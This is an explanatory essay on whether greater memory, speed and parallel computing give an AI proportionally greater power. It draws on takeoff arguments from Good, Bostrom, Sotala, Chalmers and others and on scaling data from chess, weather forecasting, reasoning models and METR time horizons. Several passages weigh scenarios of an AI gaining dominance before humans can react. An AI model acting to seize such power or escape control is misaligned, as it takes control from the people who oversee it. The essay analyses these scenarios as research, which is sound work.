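# Does greater intelligence bring proportionally greater power? Returns to working memory, thinking speed and parallel computation in arguments about AI takeoff

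## What the claim of proportional advantage says

Arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often begin with its hardware. People cannot do much to change the size or speed of their brains, but a computer program can move to a larger or faster machine, and people can run as many copies of it as their machines will hold. Many writers infer that an AI which matched humans in ability would soon far surpass them, and some infer that it could then dominate the world. These inferences depend on a claim of proportional advantage. In its simplest form, the claim is that an AI with ten times a person's working memory (the information a mind can hold and use at once), ten times the thinking speed or ten times as many workers will get ten times the result. Few writers would state it this strongly, but many arguments require something close to it. Testing the claim requires first specifying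 which inputs and results it covers, and on what scale to measure them.

### Good's machine and the idea of takeoff

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

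Much of this follows from the definition alone, since a machine that beats people at everything intellectual also beats them at design. The definition leaves open how hard it is to get from ordinary human ability to that level. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then a machine at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent. This was a guess, and he gave no argument for the figure. It is a very strong claim, because it implies that doubling the budget would take a machine from ordinary human ability to well beyond the most intelligent person.

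Later writers call the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it a takeoff. Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Many people now use "fast" more loosely, for anything from days to months. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes a "hard takeoff" as a case in which an AI quickly gathers advantages and influence and becomes a dominant power before humans have time to react. Bostrom's durations measure growth in intelligence, while Sotala's definition requires a gain in power, so an AI could go through a takeoff in Bostrom's sense without causing a hard takeoff in Sotala's.

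### What the hardware offers

Sotala assumes a minimum level of hardware that would give a digital mind about as much processing power and memory as a human brain, and counts anything beyond it as a hardware advantage.

Part of the advantage is serial speed, the number of steps of thought a system completes in a given time when each step needs the result of the last. A mind with twice the serial power of a brain might experience two seconds for each of ours and think twice as many thoughts. Small differences add up, so a mind that runs 10% faster gains more than an extra month over a year. The rest of the advantage is parallel power and memory, which Sotala treats together. Parallel computation, in which many processors work at the same time, may not shorten a task whose steps must follow one another. But Sotala suggests that it could act like a larger working memory, letting a mind pursue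 more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision. He lists copying separately, among the co-operative advantages, because what a group of copies can do with its joint wealth depends on how well the copies work together.

Bostrom gives figures for some of these differences. In a passage that appears on the research group AI Impacts' page *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with microprocessors that run at about two billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. This ratio compares components and is weak evidence of how fast either system thinks. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) points out that clock speed alone does not determine a processor's performance, and that the brain works far more in parallel than modern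 processors do. Bostrom also notes that human working memory holds about four or five chunks of information, but he warns against comparing it directly with a computer's memory chips.

The list has changed little since. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) include processing speed, working memory and exact copying among the advantages that grow as computers improve. Like Bostrom, they also count how easily copies can share what they have learned. They hold that processing speed gives AI a major advantage over biological minds even if returns diminish, which is a weaker claim than that the advantage is proportional.

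Bostrom also classifies the minds that might result, in definitions that Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote. A speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter." Faster processors lead fairly directly to the speed form, and more processors running more copies lead to the collective form. There is no comparable way to turn hardware into quality, though a larger working memory is one candidate.

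The distinction also matters for measurement. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, proposes drawing a curve for each task to show how performance rises with speed, numbers or quality. In its example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner. Ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. Nobody knows what it would mean to multiply the quality of a mind by ten, so there is not yet a scale for plotting performance against quality.

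### Resources, performance, power and design

Arguments that better hardware would make an AI dominant usually merge three separate steps. The first is that more memory, speed or copies improve performance on tasks such as proving theorems, planning and predicting. The second is that better performance gives a system more power over outcomes. The third is that a system that does more things well is also better at building more capable successors. The first step can hold without the other two. For example, a chess program with more computing power wins more games, but it gains no power over anything outside the game and no skill at writing chess programs.

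Sotala separates performance from power by distinguishing "intelligence" from "optimization power". He defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments through its mental faculties. Optimization power is the agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which also depends on its allies, its resources and its ability to get more of both. A highly intelligent agent without money, allies or access may therefore have little optimization power.

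In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Walsh objects that believers in runaway growth confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at doing it. He observed that deep learning had made computers much better at recognizing speech and objects, but that none of this had improved deep learning itself. His examples are dated, since Genewein and colleagues report that AI has begun to automate AI research. But the distinction still holds, because a system's skill at research should be measured separately from its other skills.

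The best-known statement about proportionality concerns only the step from performance to better AI. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument as a sequence of machines, each of which designs the next. If the first machine of greater than human intelligence exceeds its creator by a margin δ, intelligence keeps rising along the sequence as long as every machine can produce a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself. The argument relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, or rises in some particular way, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. The thesis only has to hold for some class of systems over enough generations, perhaps a hundred.

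Chalmers regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument and lists ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also shrink, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If the halving continued forever, the total gain would be about 21%.

The proportionality thesis does not cover hardware. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a machine that merely runs faster has not, on his terms, become more intelligent. He discusses a "speed explosion", in which faster designers build faster processors, as a separate idea that could occur with or without an intelligence explosion. The thesis does not cover power either. Chalmers notes that the capacities people care about, including the capacity to take over the world, would explode only to the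 extent that they correlate with some self-amplifying capacity, and he calls it a substantive question whether any given one does. Accepting the thesis therefore does not commit a reader to any view about the benefits of a larger memory or about who wins a conflict.

### Returns depend on the scale

Returns are the amount by which output grows when an input grows. They diminish when each added unit of input yields less than the one before. An advantage is proportional when doubling the input doubles the advantage. Three simple curves cover most of what writers on the subject mean. In the table, each curve starts at one unit of output for one unit of input.

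| Input | Proportional | Square root | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 4 |

The proportional curve is a straight line. The square-root curve flattens but keeps rising steadily, and a hundredfold increase in input always brings a tenfold increase in output. The logarithmic curve soon looks almost flat because each tenfold increase in input always adds just one unit of output. Returns diminish along both of these curves, so the phrase "diminishing returns" doesn't distinguish between them. Good expected computers to become about a million times as fast as the brain. A million units of input would give an output of a thousand on the square-root curve and seven on the logarithmic one.

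Which curve applies depends partly on how one measures the output. If a machine opens combination locks by trying every code, a thousand times the computing power lets it try a thousand times as many codes in an hour, which is a proportional return. But each extra digit on a lock multiplies the number of codes by ten, so the same increase lets it open locks only three digits longer in the same time, which is a logarithmic return. A thief facing a street of identical locks would care about codes per hour, while a locksmith who can add a digit for a few pennies would care about the number of digits.

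Walsh objects to predictions of exponentially growing intelligence on the ground that exponential growth is only linear when measured on a logarithmic scale. He calls this a quibble and assumes some reasonable scale. Chalmers similarly concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He therefore admits only measures that fit our intuitive sense of how far apart two minds are. That is reasonable, but the argument depends on comparing minds far beyond any we have met, and our intuition fails there. Bostrom's book does not solve this problem, and Benthall (2017) complains in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that it never defines intelligence in a way that can be quantified.

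The remedy is to name the output each time, such as games won, hours saved or money earned, and ask how it changes as the input grows. Genewein and colleagues frame the question about AI progress this way. They estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, larger spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, each row of the table is a year after the one before. Capabilities would also grow tenfold a year if they rise in proportion to effective compute, but would gain only a fixed amount each year if they follow its logarithm, which Genewein and colleagues would call slow. They think either outcome is possible, as is anything in between.

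### Amdahl's law

A fourth shape matters as much as the other three because it has an upper limit. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described it in 1967 for programs running on several processors. Sotala gives the formula: if a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, *n* processors complete the job 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as one.

Suppose a job takes ten hours: nine hours of calculation that many processors can share, and one hour of waiting for a measurement, so *f* is 0.9. Ten processors make the job 5.3 times as fast, a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand make it 9.9 times as fast. Going from a hundred processors to a thousand saves only about five minutes. No number of processors can make the job more than ten times as fast, because the hour of waiting remains. The same arithmetic applies if a single faster machine does the calculating, and to any project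 that alternates between thinking and steps that faster thinking cannot shorten.

A standard reply, which Sotala takes from the computer scientist John Gustafson, is that in practice people with more processors take on larger problems, and mostly the parallel part grows. Someone with a thousand processors can still take ten hours, spend one of them on the part that can't be parallelized, and do a thousand times as much calculation in the other nine. The amount of parallel calculation then grows in proportion to the number of processors, even though the original problem can be finished at most ten times faster. How much the extra calculation is worth depends on the problem, and for some problems a thousand times the detail adds almost nothing to the answer.

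### Who expects great power from intelligence

Those who expect intelligence to bring great power usually begin with the human case. Bostrom (2009), in the short essay *Superintelligence*, wrote that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth, and that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also credits human cognitive abilities with giving people the power to transform the world, but he says that people hold this power collectively and combine those abilities with the culture and technology they inherit and create. This leaves room for doubt about what one very clever mind could do alone.

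Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described the range of opinion on AI that builds better AI as three scenarios. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are logarithmic, and millions of copies of a mind like John von Neumann's accomplish only slightly more than one. In an "intelligence combustion", a view he attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy and no single system matters much. In an "intelligence explosion", the view Yudkowsky defends, one system reinvests its gains in its own hardware and software and outpaces everyone else.

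Walsh doubts the claim, and quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." He disputed runaway growth, but in 2016 he still expected machines to surpass human intelligence within thirty or forty years. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will stop near the human level, but they also stress that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. They mention Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI may prove a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt.

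## How much performance extra computing has bought

People have run chess programs and weather models on increasingly powerful computers since the 1950s, so there is a long record of what extra computing achieved in both tasks. A newer record covers language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can use more computing on a question by reasoning longer before they answer. The two records show how far performance has departed from the proportional curve, and how much that departure depends on how one measures performance.

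### Five fields since the 1950s

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the broadest history, with figures on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Thompson and colleagues counted operations, such as chess positions examined or calculations done per second, rather than what firms spend on computing, which is the usual measure in economics. The price of an operation has fallen so fast that spending is a poor measure of computing. For each field they plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the gain that went with each tenfold increase in computing. The last column below gives the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

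| Field | Measure | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 49% |
| Three-day weather forecasts | Temperature error | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to real structure, 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of wells that find oil | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% |

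The chess data run from a program that Alex Bernstein wrote in 1957 to Komodo, which played in the World Computer Chess Championship in 2019. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and later ratings come from games between programs, because people could no longer compete. The way chess programs work explains much of the pattern. A program searches a tree of possible moves. If each player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. A program therefore needs a hundred times the computing to look two moves further ahead. The engineers who built IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, planned their hardware around a similar figure of 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in speed.

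Go has almost the same slope, but computing explains only about half of the variation in performance. Better methods surely explain part of the rest. A new way of searching the tree of moves, introduced in 2006, improved Go programs significantly. The analysis starts in 1990 because little is known about the hardware of earlier Go programs.

For weather, Thompson and colleagues used temperature forecasts from the US weather agency, NOAA. The average error of its three-day forecasts fell by about half, from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. At the average growth rate they report, NOAA's computing power rose roughly a hundred-million-fold over the same period. Here too there is a physical reason. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the boxes' length, width and height takes eight times as much computation. Forecasters also run the model many times from slightly different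 starting conditions to see how far the results diverge, which can multiply the computation by 50 to 100.

The data for the other two fields are much weaker. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and could extract computing figures for only five systems. Two of the five were Google DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, and they had to guess the figure for AlphaFold by multiplying another program's by four. For oil, they had meant to study four companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or looked unreliable, which left only BP's exploratory offshore wells. Because the easiest sites are drilled first, they also adjusted BP's results for a decline in the success rate of 14 percentage points a year at constant computing power. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 points for each tenfold increase, that growth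 alone would have added more than 200 percentage points to the success rate, which is impossible without the assumed decline. The 43-point figure is very weak evidence of what another company could expect.

In all five fields, hardware and algorithms improved together, so a slope fitted to the data for computing also includes gains from whatever else was improving at the same time. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by pointing to experiments within the fields. NOAA, for example, can let a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour run for two and check whether the forecast improves. They add that the owners of these machines kept paying for bigger ones. This is good evidence that computing helps, but it doesn't establish how much of each slope is due to computing alone. They themselves cite an estimate that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer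 would have played at Kasparov's level. Giving a program ten times the computing without improving its code would probably help less than the table suggests.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear improvement takes exponential growth in computing, which makes the curve logarithmic. Economists more often assume a power law, in which output rises as the input raised to some fixed power (0.5 for a square root). When Thompson and colleagues fitted power laws to the same data, the exponents were between 0.02 and 0.11. With the exponent for chess, 0.05, ten times the computing raises the output by only 12%. In most of the fields, the power laws fit about as well as the logarithmic curves, and for Go the power law seems to fit somewhat better. The data are therefore not enough to tell a logarithmic curve from a very flat power law. On the measures in the table, though, both are far below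 the square-root curve.

### What a rating gap means in games

Elo ratings have an arbitrary zero, so a 12% rise in a rating has no clear meaning, and ratings can only be compared by the difference in points. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). This formula converts the slope for chess into an expected score against the earlier program.

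| Increase in computing | Rating lead | Expected score | Points won per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 73 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 242 | 80% | 4 |
| 100 times | 484 | 94% | 16 |
| 1,000 times | 726 | 98.5% | 65 |

The columns describe the same games, but the three measures grow differently as computing increases. The rating lead follows the logarithmic curve. The expected score climbs quickly at first and then levels off below 100%. The ratio of points won to points lost quadruples with every tenfold increase in computing, a power law with an exponent of about 0.6, slightly steeper than the square root. People can therefore cite the rating lead to argue that returns in chess are poor, or the points ratio to argue that they are large.

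The value of a lead also depends on the opponent. Thompson and colleagues compare the program Stockfish 13, rated 3547, with Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating is 2882. The comparison is loose because ratings for people and programs come from largely separate pools of games. If the ratings were directly comparable, Carlsen would score about two points in a hundred games against Stockfish. Ten times more computing would make Stockfish much stronger against other programs but would hardly change its results against people.

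### Longer thinking in language models

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 (2024), writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and a longer chain uses more computing. This method extends a single attempt rather than making many attempts in parallel.

When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart on which accuracy rose in a nearly straight line as the model thought for longer. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each further percentage point of accuracy requires multiplying the computing by the same factor. He thought many people had read the chart too optimistically. The line also can't stay straight forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Over a wide enough range, the curve is S-shaped, steepest in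 the middle and flat at both ends.

Ord reports in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that, on the steep part, a hundredfold increase in computing per answer typically raises a model's score from about 20% to about 80%. This was true of o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and of Anthropic's first reasoning model on another version of the same test. Several OpenAI models improved similarly on ARC-AGI 1, a set of visual puzzles. But some combinations of model, method and test level off below 80% or climb more slowly.

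These figures can be converted to odds, as the chess ratings were. A model that gets 20% right has one success for every four failures, and at 80% it has four successes for every failure. The odds therefore improve sixteenfold for a hundredfold increase in computing, or fourfold for each tenfold increase, the same as in chess. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the chess figure comes from decades of different programs and Ord's comes from individual models. Still, people usually describe both records as logarithmic, and in both the odds of success seem to grow slightly faster than the square root of computing.

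The shape of the curve makes it easy to misjudge progress between models. OpenAI's o3 scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI 1, where o1 had reached 32%, but the highest-scoring version of o3 used more than a thousand times as much computing as the cheapest version of o1. It cost about $3,000 to solve a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. The o3 models had also had extra training for this test. Many observers still took the higher score for a leap in ability within a few months. Ord thought o3 was probably the better model at equal cost, but nobody had published results for the two at the same level of computing, so it was impossible to tell how much better.

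Extra computing can also go into training. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports a gain of about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, for each tenfold increase in training compute, once models were large enough to beat guessing. On hard mathematics problems the gain was about 17 points, with much more scatter. Ord looked at reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices on problems and gets rewards for correct answers. He estimates that raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes a 10,000-fold increase in this kind of training, compared with a hundredfold increase in thinking time. However, a developer pays for training only once, while longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer.

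More thinking sometimes makes answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. Some were simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details, and some models became more likely to use those details the longer they reasoned. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out this failure, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

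### The length of tasks that models complete

The fastest growth on record is in a different kind of measure, called the time horizon. METR, a research organization in Berkeley, California, gives AI models tasks that skilled people have also done, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It records how long each task takes a person, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

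This measure gauges a task's difficulty by the hours it takes a person. When AI agents can complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it didn't reliably complete tasks of roughly that length. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

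METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, up from about an hour in March 2025.

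A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, which seems hard to reconcile with the flat curves for chess, weather and longer thinking. Much of the difference arises because Thompson and colleagues and Ord plotted performance against computing, while METR plots it against the date. Over a year, developers buy more hardware, train larger models, improve their algorithms and let models think for longer. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute also grows about tenfold a year. If so, time horizons have lately been growing roughly in proportion to it. The older doubling time of seven months is equivalent to a little over threefold growth a year, which would be close to the square-root curve if effective compute was already growing tenfold a year. This only compares two approximate growth rates, and nobody has measured how time horizons respond when computing alone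 changes.

The growth rate is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than is typical, every horizon could be off by a factor of about 2.3. The trend also appears outside METR's tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converted scores on a separate machine-learning benchmark into human hours and found a doubling time of about five months.

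A computer can check the answers to both sets of tasks, which makes them the easiest place for developers to use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a recent speed-up on three measures of progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other work may not have seen it. Some of METR's newer tests require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Horizons on everyday work also appear to be much shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long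 as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. If that continues, the pace of tenfold a year applies to tidy, checkable tasks, and progress on ordinary work is slower.

### Why the same progress looks slow and fast

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a method that psychologists use for exams. Each system gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the difference between them determines the odds of success. The scores are not measured in hours. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability against release date, then shifted and stretched the scale to fit METR's chart of time horizons, the two charts were almost identical. METR's chart has a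 logarithmic vertical axis, so each doubling of the horizon takes up the same height. Ability therefore rose by roughly equal steps as the horizon kept doubling. Elo ratings are built in much the same way, from the odds of winning, and they grew steadily in the chess record.

Reliability over many steps is one explanation of how small improvements can produce large proportional gains. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarizes Ord's suggestion that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. It has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If its accuracy rises by less than one percentage point, to 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 693 steps, about ten times as long.

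Real tasks are less regular than this. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size like a thermometer's degrees. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. On this view, whether AI is improving exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it.

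Lewis is right about ability in general, but power can still be measured by some result people care about outside the test. The right result to measure depends on the situation. In a contest, it is the chance of beating the actual opponent, which can rise quickly and then stop mattering, as it did for chess programs playing against people. Where a single success is enough, the important change comes when the chance of success rises above zero. Lewis gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero would be transformative and a higher one would be a bonus. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* similarly argues that logarithmic returns may rule out expensive thinking for everyday use, but that a $100,000 query would be worth the money if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not.

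Small gains can also be valuable because many people benefit from them. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, so a gain of a third of a degree may easily cover the cost of a supercomputer. But that gain would give the agency that owns the supercomputer very little power over anyone else, particularly if it publishes the forecasts. METR's measure is more relevant to power, because a system that can complete week-long tasks can take over work that now requires employees. How long a task takes doesn't indicate what finishing it is worth, though, or whether the tasks in the test resemble the work that decides a conflict between firms or states.

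### Better methods move the curve

Each curve of performance against computing shows what a particular family of methods can do with more computing. Ord distinguishes several ways a new method can change the curve. It may shift the curve to the left, so that each level of performance takes a fixed fraction of the computing it did before. It may also make the curve steeper, or make it level off at a greater height. He regards these last two changes as more impressive, since a fixed proportional reduction is soon used up when the computing needed rises exponentially. His example of a steeper curve is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program skip lines of play that can't affect its choice of move. At best, this halves the exponent in the computing needed to look ahead, so the program can search about twice as far with the same computing.

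Weather forecasts have recently become more accurate while needing far less computing. A conventional model calculates the physics of the atmosphere step by step, and each forecast needs a supercomputer. With these models, a thousandfold increase in computing went with an improvement of one degree Fahrenheit in the three-day forecast. Learned models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere directly. *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) introduced Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on a single specialized machine. It was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that conventional system, brought its own learned model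 into regular service in 2025 and estimated that it uses about a thousand times less energy per forecast. Training a learned model, however, takes much more computing than making a single forecast with it.

Protein folding changed even more. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a chain of moderate size could fold in 10^300 ways, too many for any conceivable computer to try. AlphaFold 2 instead learned from known structures how chains tend to fold, and it scored about 92 out of 100. It also used far more computing than the earlier systems in the sample, and five data points are too few to separate the effect of the hardware from that of the new design.

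Both advances required data as well as computing and clever design. AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories over half a century. GraphCast learned from a reconstruction of past weather that combined millions of observations with the output of a conventional physics model, so the new forecasting method depended partly on the old one.

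## Do hard problems put a ceiling on intelligence?

Some critics of AI forecasts argue that better hardware will never carry an AI far ahead of people. They draw on computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Chess positions multiply with every extra move a program looks ahead, and the possible shapes of a protein multiply with every extra link in its chain. The critics see a general limit in problems like these. If the time and memory needed grow steeply with a problem's size, a machine with vastly more computing power than its rivals can still solve only slightly larger problems.

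### P, NP and the worst case

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the required computation grows with the size of the problem. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as n² or n³ for n items. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which anyone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In the travelling salesman problem, which is in NP, a salesman has a list of cities and wants to know whether some round trip visits them all in under 5,000 kilometers. Finding such a trip may take a very long search, but checking one only requires adding up its distances.

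Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved whether the reverse is true. Most experts expect that it is not, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve. This "P versus NP" question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (The News International, *AI and P vs NP problem*, 2026).

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. If it also belongs to NP, it is NP-complete. The standard example is 3-SAT, which has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition contains three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and a solution must make at least one of them true in every condition. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 variables.

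These classes usually describe the worst case. A method counts as polynomial only if it stays within its limit and gives the right answer on every input. The classes also describe how the number of steps grows as problems become indefinitely large, and they leave out how long each step takes. Theorems about them are therefore very general, but they give little information about the problems that a business or an army ordinarily faces.

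### What a thousand times more computing buys

Suppose a computer has just enough time to solve a problem with 50 items. This table shows the largest problem it could solve in the same time with more computing power.

| How the cost grows | Now | 1,000 times the computing | 1,000,000 times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the size | 50 | 50,000 | 50,000,000 |
| With the cube of the size | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
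| Doubles with each added item | 50 | 60 | 70 |

If the computing a problem requires grows in proportion to the problem's size, a thousand times more computing solves a problem a thousand times larger. If it grows with the cube of the size, the problem can be only ten times larger, because 10³ is a thousand. If it doubles with each added item, a thousand times more computing adds only about ten items to whatever the computer could handle before, because ten doublings multiply the computing required by 1,024. This gain is logarithmic, like that of the thief with a faster machine for opening combination locks.

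### The argument from complexity to weak AI

The writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, turned the critics' reasoning into explicit steps in order to test them:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to difficult complexity classes. Examples include planning tours, 3-SAT, training neural networks, proving theorems and playing Go.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the problems are small.
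3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all of them together do too, so AI will change little in the long run.

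Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but considers each of the first five steps questionable or false. Gwern's version of the second step covers any task "in NP or higher", but NP includes all the easy problems in P, so the step has to be limited to NP-hard problems. The first three steps are about problems and algorithms, while the later ones, on rewards and consequences, are about power because they depend on whether small advantages compound.

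Gwern drew the argument from looser versions. In the essay *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, Ramez Naam objected to fast takeoffs on the ground that most real-world problems do not scale linearly. His main example is computational chemistry. A dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing as it did when the field began in the 1950s, yet predicting how molecules behave is still hard. Naam wrote that even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size, so a trillion times the computing handles a problem a million times as large. CCSD(T), a widely used and much more accurate method, takes time proportional to the seventh power of the size, so the same increase handles a molecule only about 50 times as large. If the computing required doubled with each added particle, a trillionfold increase would add just 40 particles. Naam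 also described the travelling salesman problem and some cases of protein folding as exponentially hard, and he suspected that designing a better mind is too.

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that people who work at the edge of hard mathematical problems would never lack work, because theorists have proved that some of these problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers. He also observed that AI's most impressive successes had been in games like chess and Go. Gwern replies that chess and Go are hard in exactly the sense Myhrvold had in mind. The computation needed for perfect play grows extremely fast as the board gets larger, and nobody has worked out perfect play even for the ordinary chessboard. Programs still beat the world champions, because they only need to play better than their opponents to win.

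Walsh gives computational complexity as one of several reasons to doubt runaway growth in intelligence. Even hardware that improves exponentially cannot keep up with a method whose computing requirements grow faster than exponentially. He concedes that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case and that AI researchers mostly rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. But he argues that heuristics also have limits, and that even a superhuman intelligence that accepts approximate answers will be unable to solve some classes of problem.

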